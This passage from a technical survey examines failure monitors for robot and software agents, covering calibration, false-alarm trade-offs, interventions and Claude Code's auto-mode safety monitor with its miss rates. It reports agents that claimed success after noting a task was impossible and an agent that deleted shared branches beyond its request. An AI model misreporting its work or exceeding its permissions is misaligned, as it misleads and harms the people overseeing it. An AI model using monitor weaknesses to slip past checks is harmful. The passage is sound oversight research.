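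Like STAC, VLA-FAIL has trouble detecting confident mistakes. Seligmann and colleagues note that it can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instructions. If a robot smoothly packs tomatoes after being told to pack soup, its plans are consistent with one another and its internal numbers may look normal. The researchers suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does.

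### Progress probes

A robot that has stalled or dropped something usually falls behind schedule, though one that ignores its instructions may not. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this in their monitor, the progress probe, which is a linear formula that estimates what fraction of the task's time remains from the internal activity of π0.5. They train it on successful runs, and nobody has to label the steps by hand because the fraction remaining at step $t$ of a run of length $T$ is $1 - t/T$.

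The risk score compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what the clock would suggest:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 100 steps, about 40% of the task should remain at step 60. Suppose the robot has dropped the lid and its internal activity resembles that of an early step, so that the probe's estimate is 80%. The score is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and a threshold of 0.3 would trigger an alarm.

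The formula also works partly as a timer, since any run that goes on long enough will set off the alarm. At step 150, for example, the expected fraction remaining is −0.5, so the score would be 0.5 even if the probe's estimate were zero. An alarm is reasonable by then, because something has probably gone wrong, but this makes late detections less impressive. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had caught 19% of simulated failures by the halfway point of the run and 64% by the end.

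The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per check because it uses numbers π0.5 has already computed. SAFE takes 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, a difference that hardly matters when the policy itself takes tens of milliseconds to plan. The reward model Robometer takes 550 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long as the probe, and that difference could determine whether a robot can run the monitor at every step.

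### Comparison with monitors trained on failures

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on the same 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. SAFE and the fine-tuned version of Robometer were trained on 300 failed runs and 300 successful ones. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs. For the last column, the researchers trained each monitor except Robometer on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits.

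| Monitor | Trained on failures? | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, network with memory | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.92 | not tested |
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| logpZO (from FAIL-Detect) | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliar scene (from FIPER) | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Plan entropy (from FIPER) | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
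| STAC | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the best success-only monitors came within about three points of those built with examples of failure, a small loss for not having to record 300 failures. The gap was wider when the researchers scored individual steps instead of whole runs, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the progress probe and 0.89 for the simpler version of SAFE. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SAFE caught 77% of failures by the end of the run, compared with 64% for the probe.

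The monitors that measure unfamiliarity did much worse on unseen tasks, probably because everything about a new task looks unfamiliar, whether it is going well or badly. The progress probe and plan entropy still worked on them because falling behind schedule and hesitating between plans can mean much the same thing in different tasks.

The results from a real robot arm are harder to interpret because the reported averages do not match the results for each task. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 runs of each of six tasks and scored individual steps. They report average AUROCs of 0.78 for the progress probe, 0.75 for fine-tuned Robometer, 0.73 for the simpler version of SAFE and 0.69 for logpZO. A plain average of the six tasks gives 0.72 for the probe, 0.70 for Robometer, 0.58 for SAFE and 0.76 for logpZO, which would put logpZO first. On either calculation, success-only monitors did at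 least as well as those trained on failures, but the order among them is unclear.

The probe's worst real task was pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Its AUROC was 0.26, meaning it usually gave higher risk scores to good steps than to bad ones. Spilled beans take up little of the camera image, and the robot can keep pouring on schedule while it spills them. But when the researchers trained the probe without this task, its AUROC on the task was 0.84. With only about ten failures per task, neither number is very reliable.

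### Supervision that remains

All of these monitors need human judgement. A simple pass mark may not be enough to pick out the successful runs. Agia and colleagues removed runs from their calibration set by hand if the policy had finished the task in an unacceptable way, for example with jerky movements. A robot can close a box but damage its lids, and if such runs stay in the set, the monitor will treat the damage as normal. The researchers also tried to save work by calibrating on the original human demonstrations, but false alarms rose significantly because the policy's own successful runs differ from a person's.

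The calibration set can be small, which saves effort but makes the threshold fragile. With ten successful runs, the 95th percentile is close to the highest score, so one unusual run can shift the threshold a long way.

Sentinel's vision-language model also depends on a task description, which can include failures to watch for. For Push Chair, the description specifies that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without rotating to the left or right, and the policy usually failed because the chair rotated away. The model had no recordings of failures, but its instructions included the main one. By this report's definition, that is explicit supervision of an anticipated failure.

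Designers also have to choose a signal that suits the policy. Some signals need access to the inside of the policy's network, which companies often do not provide, as *ActProbe* (2026) points out in favour of a monitor that reads only the policy's planned movements. Even with full access, the right choice may not be obvious. In simulated tests by Seligmann and colleagues, STAC's average area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. The choice of language model mattered just as much for Sentinel. GPT-4o was the best of three on Close Box but flagged 95% of successful runs on Cover Object, where Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. (All three models date from 2024, and current ones may be more consistent.)

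Failed runs can influence a monitor's settings even when the monitor never trains on them. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that gave each method its best results across the test tasks, using a measure that rewards early detection of failures. The comparison is fair because they treated every method this way. But someone with no recorded failures could not choose settings like this. They would have to guess, and their monitor would probably be less accurate than the published one.

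## Setting the alarm and acting on it

A risk score is useful only once someone has chosen an alarm threshold and decided what happens when a run crosses it. Kumar and colleagues measured the effects of both choices for CURA, a monitor they built for a desktop agent. The agent was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. It failed 71 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of them. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

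The agent's instructions may partly explain this. They reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and barred the agent from questioning an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task could not be done, then claimed success. A smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same set of tasks, but 118 of its 214 success claims were false.

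### A running total that can fall

At every step, CURA adds six signals into one number, $S_t$. The signals include the amount of text the agent writes, how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "try again", and how far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs. Each signal counts in standard deviations from its normal level, with the sign arranged so that a larger number means more risk. CURA then keeps a running total,

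$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0,\; k = 0.5,$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it dates from the 1950s.

Subtracting $k$ makes the total drift down while the steps look ordinary, whereas STAC's total can only grow. The lower limit of zero keeps a long smooth stretch from pushing the total so low that it would hide later trouble. If the first six values of $S_t$ are 0.2, 3.0, −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, the total goes 0, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5. The odd second step has almost no lasting effect, but the three odd steps in a row at the end would set off an alarm with a threshold of 5.47.

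### Choosing the threshold from successful runs

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs alone. They fit the signals on one group of these runs and use the rest for calibration. The designer picks a false-alarm budget, such as 10% of successful runs. The procedure starts at the highest candidate threshold, counts how many calibration runs would have set off the alarm, and tests whether that count is low enough to rule out a true rate above the budget. It lowers the threshold until a candidate fails the test, then uses the last one that passed.

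For example, with 100 calibration runs and a 10% false-alarm budget, a threshold passes if it gives at most four false alarms. If the true rate were 10%, four or fewer would occur 2.4% of the time, which is within the 5% chance of error the procedure allows. Five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, so a threshold that gives five fails. This margin explains why the measured rates below are lower than the budgets.

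| False-alarm budget | Threshold $\theta$ | Measured false-alarm rate | Recall | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The strictest threshold gives the longest median warning because it catches only long failures, which have many steps left when the alarm sounds. In any single run, a lower threshold triggers the alarm at least as early as a higher one. Half of all failed runs ended within about 23 steps, so a median warning of 31 steps does not describe a typical failure. CURA caught none of the failures in document editing or media playback, which mostly ended quickly.

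Kumar and colleagues call these thresholds certified. At the 10% budget, this means that, with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration runs, at most 10% of successful runs from the same source will set off the alarm. They checked this by randomly splitting the successful runs 200 times and measuring false alarms on runs not used for fitting or calibration. The false alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% allowed. Average recall was 41%.

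The certificate sets no minimum for recall, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. It also doesn't show that a run without an alarm succeeded, or that an alarm is probably right. It applies to the average over all successful runs, and false alarms are more frequent in some kinds of task than in others. At the 10% budget, the alarm went off in 10.8% of successful runs that used several applications and in none that used the image editor.

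The guarantee also lapses when the agent changes. After Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled at the old threshold. An operator who updates the agent every few weeks would need a new set of confirmed successes each time.

### When failures are rare

At the 10% budget, CURA raised 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones, a precision of 61%. That depends on a benchmark hard enough for the agent to fail a fifth of its tasks. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, precision is

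$$\frac{\text{recall}\times\pi}{\text{recall}\times\pi + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the same agent does easier work and fails 2% of the time, while recall stays at 42.3% and the false-alarm rate at 6.6%. Of 1,000 runs, 20 fail, and the monitor catches eight or nine of them. It also raises about 65 false alarms on the 980 successes, so precision is about 12%. The strictest threshold would raise precision only to 19% and would miss almost three-quarters of the failures. For half the alarms to be real at 42.3% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.9%.

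Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did the same calculation for a detector with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it. That seems right for CURA too. In the 2% example, a reviewer who opened the 73 or so flagged runs would find eight or nine failures, whereas 73 runs picked at random would contain one or two.

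### What a timer would have caught

As with STAC, a monitor for software agents can score well by measuring little more than the length of a run. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 660 runs in which an agent handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72. Their best single signal, the distance of the agent's internal activity from its average on successful runs, reached 0.79 but fell to 0.68 after they adjusted it for transcript length. Transcript length was also unreliable as a signal, scoring 0.74 on the airline tasks but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the shop tasks.

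CURA has the same problem when it scores finished runs. Its AUROC was 0.83, against 0.80 for a simple count of the text the agent had written, and the difference was not statistically significant. CURA compares more favourably during the run. Kumar and colleagues calibrated two simpler alarms in the same way, one that used only the amount of text and one that went off at a fixed step. At the 10% budget, where the fixed step was 40, CURA caught 42% of failures and the simpler alarms each caught 34%, a difference of six failures out of 71. At the 20% budget, CURA caught 61%, the fixed-step alarm 47% and the text alarm 38%.

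Some monitors also identify the step at which a run went wrong, and an even cruder rule, always naming the last step, can do well at this. It was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of runs. Most of those agents had failed by giving up, and the convention is to label such a failure at the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. When the researchers replayed runs, they could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 11% of 596 failures. The last-step rule was close to chance on those confirmed cases. Several published methods clearly beat such rules on other benchmarks, so a monitor can be skilled at locating failures, but raw accuracy alone doesn't establish that it is.

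### Good separation, noisy alarms

A monitor with an excellent AUROC may still be unusable once it has a threshold. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded the internal activity of OpenVLA, a robot policy, on five simulated tasks. A black rectangle over part of the camera image cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, it separated those steps from others with an AUROC of 0.972.

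The researchers set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal image. The monitor raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run in those conditions. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot also fails many tasks with a normal image. But this threshold almost guarantees frequent warnings, because 5% of steps can exceed it and each run has many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. CURA's budget avoids this problem because it applies to whole runs.

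The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high. The classifier's training and test runs started from the same arrangements of objects, and its AUROC fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it.

*CatchBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in recorded runs of software agents, which were altered so that a step relied on out-of-date information. When a run was known to have failed, one method could identify the altered step 70% of the time. In live monitoring with a false-alarm rate of 6%, one score caught 6% of the altered runs, no better than chance, and another caught 12%. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but success at finding the faulty step in a known failure is clearly poor evidence of success at detecting failures live.

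### Stopping the run

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run. Kumar and colleagues calculated how this would have affected their 361 runs, using an empirical threshold (without the certificate) tuned to give false alarms on 10% of successes. Stopping would have saved 28% of the text the agent generated, but it would also have cut off 29 successful runs, lowering the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. A stricter threshold would have saved 18% of the text and lowered that share by only 1.6 points.

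Stopping can't turn a failure into a success, so it always lowers the success rate or leaves it unchanged. It helps by saving computation and preventing harm. At the 2% failure rate in the earlier example, there are between seven and eight false alarms for every correct one, so stopping makes sense only if preventing a failure is worth more than losing seven or eight finished tasks. That could easily be true when an agent is about to delete a database, but it is unlikely when the agent is formatting slides.

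Stopping a robot may be dangerous, and even a harmless stop leaves the task unfinished. Mahato and Ren also tried sending the robot a do-nothing command or repeating its last movement during a warning. They point out that neither response identifies what is wrong in the scene or recovers the task.

### Asking a person

An alarm can instead pause the run and ask a person whether to continue. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask permission by default before running commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the commands were presumably safe, so this figure alone does not show that people had stopped reading the requests.

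An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative that it sells. Still, the drop suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

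At a 2% failure rate, seven out of eight of CURA's alarms would be false, and a person receiving them might well start to dismiss them. People may give more thought to rarer and more substantial questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

### Blocking one action

Software agents seldom have a proven backup controller like the one in a Simplex design. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a milder fallback in which the monitor blocks a single action and returns the reason to the agent, which can then look for a safer approach.

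Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder. The rest go through a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens them all and sends only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. In the first check, a language model answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates it again with written reasoning.

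The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because persuasive explanations might lead it to a bad decision. It is meant to prevent incidents like one in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and the agent began deleting them from the shared server as well.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
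| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses on real actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that both the agent and its user overlooked.

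These rates are per action and CURA's are per run, so they cannot be compared directly. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. That chance is tolerable only because a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The monitor hands the decision to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

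In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. After Anthropic improved auto mode, its miss rate on a set of attacks built to defeat it fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Handing over to a stronger model

CURA's alarm can also trigger help from a more capable model. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the certified threshold for the 20% budget. When the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then either gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. Opus 5 could intervene at most twice per run. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. When Opus 5 instead planned all the failed tasks from the start, 23 also succeeded.

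So with the alarm, there were as many recoveries while the stronger model was used on about half as many tasks. This does not show that the alarm went off on the right tasks, because the two arrangements used Opus 5 in different ways and recovered partly different tasks, and the researchers did not test interventions at random moments. Some recoveries probably came from the second attempt alone. Kumar and colleagues say that 13 in each arrangement are consistent with ordinary variation between reruns.

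The same threshold also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 runs that had originally succeeded. When the researchers reran those with Opus 5 on call, eight failed. With 23 recoveries and eight losses, the number of solved tasks rises from 290 (80.3%) to 305 (84.5%). The new figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reran all but one of the failures but only the flagged successes.

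### When intervening does harm

The balance between recoveries and losses determines whether any intervention is worthwhile. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express it in a short formula. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

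$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

For CURA's handover, $r$ is 23 out of 70, or 33%, and $d$ is 8 out of 290, or 2.8%. The handover therefore breaks even at a failure rate of about 8%. If the agent failed only 2% of its tasks and the other figures stayed the same, calling in Opus 5 would lower the success rate by about two points. This estimate is rough, since two of the eight losses happened without any intervention and some of the recoveries were due to luck. But a response that helps on a difficult benchmark could still do harm in routine use.

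Vasudev and colleagues trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, but found that acting on its alarms could sharply reduce an agent's success rate. They tried undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning to its record. On a set of questions that require several searches, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38% or lower, while GLM-4.7's fell by zero to four percentage points. Most of the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and the warning made it abandon that answer.

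A better monitor would not have helped much. Even if the alarm had sounded only on runs that were going to fail, the gain would have been 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. The interventions helped one small model on household tasks in a text simulation, raising its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, because it failed so often that there were few successful runs to disrupt. All the agents in the study are well behind current ones, which may cope better with interruptions.

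The content of the intervention also matters. Knowing the cause of a failure helped the agents in LEAF a lot, but CURA cannot identify the cause. Its signals were close to chance at distinguishing failures that a better plan would fix from other failures, so Opus 5 had to diagnose the problem itself.

### Damage prevented, net of interruptions

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures detection and response together. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock records. A second model supervises them. It sees the run so far and each irreversible action before it happens, and may replace one action per run. It does not know whether the run will fail.

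The simulation can return to any earlier state, so the researchers can measure the effect of replacing an action. They let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, then subtract the second success rate from the first. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five without it, the effect is 60 points. They then deduct 5 points for each interruption. The supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

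| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | Intervened, failing runs | Intervened, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

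The five have almost identical recall, since each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. They differ mainly in how much their interventions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol helped much more when it could read a whole failed run afterwards and choose one action to change, with an effect of 45 points. During live runs, 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent look something up, often early on, and the agent could still make the same mistake later.

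The replay method also shows that the last-step rule, which matches the labels in other datasets, is much less useful for repairing a run. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol change the final action of every failed run, the effect of its changes fell from 45 to 28 points.

The failures in this test were unusually predictable because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent had failed at least twice in three attempts and seldom recovered from by itself. Failures also made up 71% of the runs. If only 2% of runs had failed and each supervisor had behaved the same way, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would have fallen to about +1, and GPT-6 Luna's and GPT-6.1 Sol's would have been slightly below zero. Even the sign of these small scores is uncertain, because there were only 25 successful runs from which to estimate the false alarm rate.

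## Failures that monitors miss in open-ended settings

A setting is open-ended when nobody can list all the tasks, surroundings and acceptable outcomes beforehand. A robot that tidies kitchens works in such a setting, because one household keeps fruit in a bowl and another keeps it in the fridge, and either kitchen may contain a gadget the robot has never handled. A robot that closes the same kind of box all day does not, since it has one task and one correct result. Gao and colleagues add that the task, the surroundings and the robot's own body can change together, which makes it hard to work out what the robot needs to relearn.

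Monitors miss failures in open-ended settings for four main reasons. The monitor's data may contain no trace of the failure, or the run may end before enough evidence has built up. The monitor may measure how unusual a run is rather than whether it failed. And for some requirements, no finite record can prove a violation. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, where a scoring program determines what counts as success. Failures are probably harder to detect in real kitchens and offices, which have no such program.

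### Failures that leave no trace

In a document-editing task that Kumar and colleagues replayed in detail, the agent carried out its edits exactly as planned. But the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style and included deletions that the scoring program penalised. The run would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99 in 32 steps.

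The agent's behaviour was indistinguishable in the good run and the bad one, so if the monitor, CURA, had a threshold low enough to flag the bad run, it would probably have flagged the good one too.

CURA's recall varied a good deal between types of task. These figures are for its 10% false-alarm budget.

| Type of task | Failures | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 28 | 17 | 61% |
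| Spreadsheets | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Browser | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Documents | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Media player | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Five other types | 19 | 8 | 42% |

The two recall scores of zero are based on five failures in total. If CURA's true recall on those tasks were 42%, the same as on the whole benchmark, it would still miss all five about 6% of the time. CURA caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that use several applications and 13 of 43 on all other tasks, a contrast based on more cases. Kumar and colleagues explain that CURA does best when an agent struggles for a long time. The failures it misses typically end quickly, with little repetition, and the agent then confidently claims success.

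Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a similar pattern with another monitor. This monitor is trained on successful runs to predict the data from each next step, including the tools the agent uses and a compressed version of its text, and it adds up its prediction errors. On ATBench, another project's collection of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe, it caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those where the agent had used more access than it should have, 47% where the agent had relied on a tool's output without checking it, and 4% where the problem was inaccurate information. An agent that gives a customer the wrong opening hours can use the same tools and the same number of steps as one that gives the right hours.

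The best solution is to collect data that do contain a trace of the failure. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its friction or contact with other things uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. A robot could press lightly on each corner of a lid before reporting that the box is closed. Dubey similarly added measurements of what a software agent's tools returned, such as whether a search result was relevant to the query. This raised recall on corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

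The extra measurements cannot reveal a wrong value that looks normal. If the listed price is £45 and a faulty tool returns £54, the agent's record contains nothing odd, and only checking the price list would expose the mistake. For cases like the document, Kumar and colleagues propose a separate monitor, which they have not built, to read the plan and pick out the edits that rest only on the agent's beliefs. It could still approve an edit if the agent had found a real style guide and misread it.

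### Failures that end too soon

Monitors that add up evidence over several steps need time to raise an alarm. CURA's threshold at the 10% budget is 16.97. If each step after a mistake adds 2.5 to a running total that starts at zero, the total takes seven steps to reach the threshold. If the run ends three steps after the mistake, the total reaches only 7.5 and the monitor raises no alarm.

Failures this quick can be common. Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, another outside collection, which has 771 failed runs. The monitor caught none of the 61% that ended within three steps of going wrong. It caught 51% of those that continued for at least nine steps after going wrong, but there were only 53 of these.

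The monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many. However, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 75% of the time. The ranking carried over to another project's agents, but the threshold did not.

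When there is no time for a warning, a monitor can still check the result once the agent claims success. Kumar and colleagues' agent had a "verifying" stage that checked nothing and passed every claim. Even a very simple check can help. In 30 of Dubey's runs where failures arose naturally, the agent stopped without an answer seven times. A few lines of code that looked for an empty or unfinished last step found all seven cases and raised no false alarms.

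Dubey's more ambitious checks used the results returned by an agent's tools to recalculate the total it had reported, and tested whether the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms on 63 successful runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the successful runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from those runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

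A late alarm can still be useful if the agent can return to an earlier step. Dubey moved failed runs back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same point.

These checks work because the tasks have totals to recalculate and a known set of required calls. In an open-ended setting, someone would have to write new checks for each kind of task, which brings back explicit supervision. A general-purpose judge would avoid that work, but Kumar and colleagues found that a language model performed at chance when asked whether a single screenshot violated expectations. They also estimate that fixes outside the agent's own decision-making, including a check on claims, could have prevented at most about 22 of its 71 failures. A check at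 the end comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

Some checks can run earlier, such as one by Dubey that tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information, nearly always within one step, and flagged none of 1,825 successful runs. It cannot detect the £54 price, because that price has a valid form.

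### Unusual runs and failed runs

A success-only monitor can give four results, two of which are mistakes.

| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The usual box, lid flat. No alarm, correctly. | The lid catches on the rim but looks flat from above. No alarm, so the monitor misses the failure. |
| Unfamiliar | A box in a new colour, lid flat. False alarm. | The lid slips from the gripper and lands on the floor. Alarm, correctly. |

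Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, studied the same problem in networks that classify images. Researchers often test monitors on how well they recognise out-of-distribution images, which are images unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should instead test whether a monitor recognises the network's errors.

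To show the difference, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of errors in most tests, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. The detector can also raise many false alarms on altered images. One network classified 94% of the original images correctly and 80% after the researchers doubled their brightness, so if a monitor flagged every brightened image, four in five alarms would be false.

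A detector of unfamiliar images misses a larger share of a network's errors when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images wrong and every unfamiliar one wrong. If half of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector catches 5,000 of the 5,300 errors, or 94%. If only 100 are unfamiliar, it catches 100 of 694, or 14%. A robot that spends most days in the same kitchen is closer to the second case.

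Real detectors are far from perfect even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Many use the network's uncertainty or the distance between its internal numbers for an input and those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures whether an image comes from outside the training data. For example, a blurry photograph can be hard to classify even if the training set was full of blurry photographs. They find that larger models and more data do not remove the problem.

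One approach is to combine monitors that look for different things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three for software that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. One checks whether the designers allowed for the current conditions, another checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a third looks for signs of an error in the network's internal activity or output. The third comes closest to detecting failure itself, but it misses errors that leave no such sign. Dario and colleagues also note that some failures come from faults that no input image can represent.

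The usual response to false alarms on unfamiliar successes is to recalibrate the monitor. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model, then used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. After Dubey refitted it to the second model's successful runs, the AUROC was 0.885. A monitor's ranking of runs therefore does not always carry over to a new agent, although it did on AFTraj-2K.

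Refitting a monitor may not be enough if the new agent fails in a different way. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt CURA's finished-run score for a much weaker agent, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of steps. Run length and amount of text alone gave an AUROC of 0.784, and adding CURA's other signals lowered it to 0.768.

In an open-ended setting, conditions may change daily, faster than anyone can collect the new confirmed successes needed to recalibrate a monitor. Recalibration also doesn't help a monitor catch failures that resemble those successes.

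### What a monitor can learn from successes

It might seem that a monitor with enough successful runs would eventually recognise anything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in general it would not. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and chooses a detector from a set $H$. A situation $D$ consists of a distribution of familiar data, a distribution of unfamiliar data, and the share $\alpha$ of cases that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

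$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every situation under consideration. $R_D$ is the detector's average loss, so with enough examples the algorithm must do almost as well as the best detector in $H$, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

One theorem concerns overlap, where some data could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Detection is not learnable if three conditions hold:

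- The situations include every share $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
- The familiar and unfamiliar data overlap in at least one situation.
- For that situation, $H$ contains detectors with a loss as close to zero as one likes on the familiar data alone, and others that do equally well on the unfamiliar data alone.

In the storage box example, suppose every closed lid looks flat from above, and so do 40% of the lids that have caught on the rim. If a share $\alpha$ of runs fail, a monitor that accepts flat images is wrong on $0.4\alpha$ of all runs, and one that rejects them is wrong on $1-\alpha$. Accepting them is therefore better only when fewer than about 71% of runs fail. Successful runs contain no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm that learns only from them can make the right choice in every situation.

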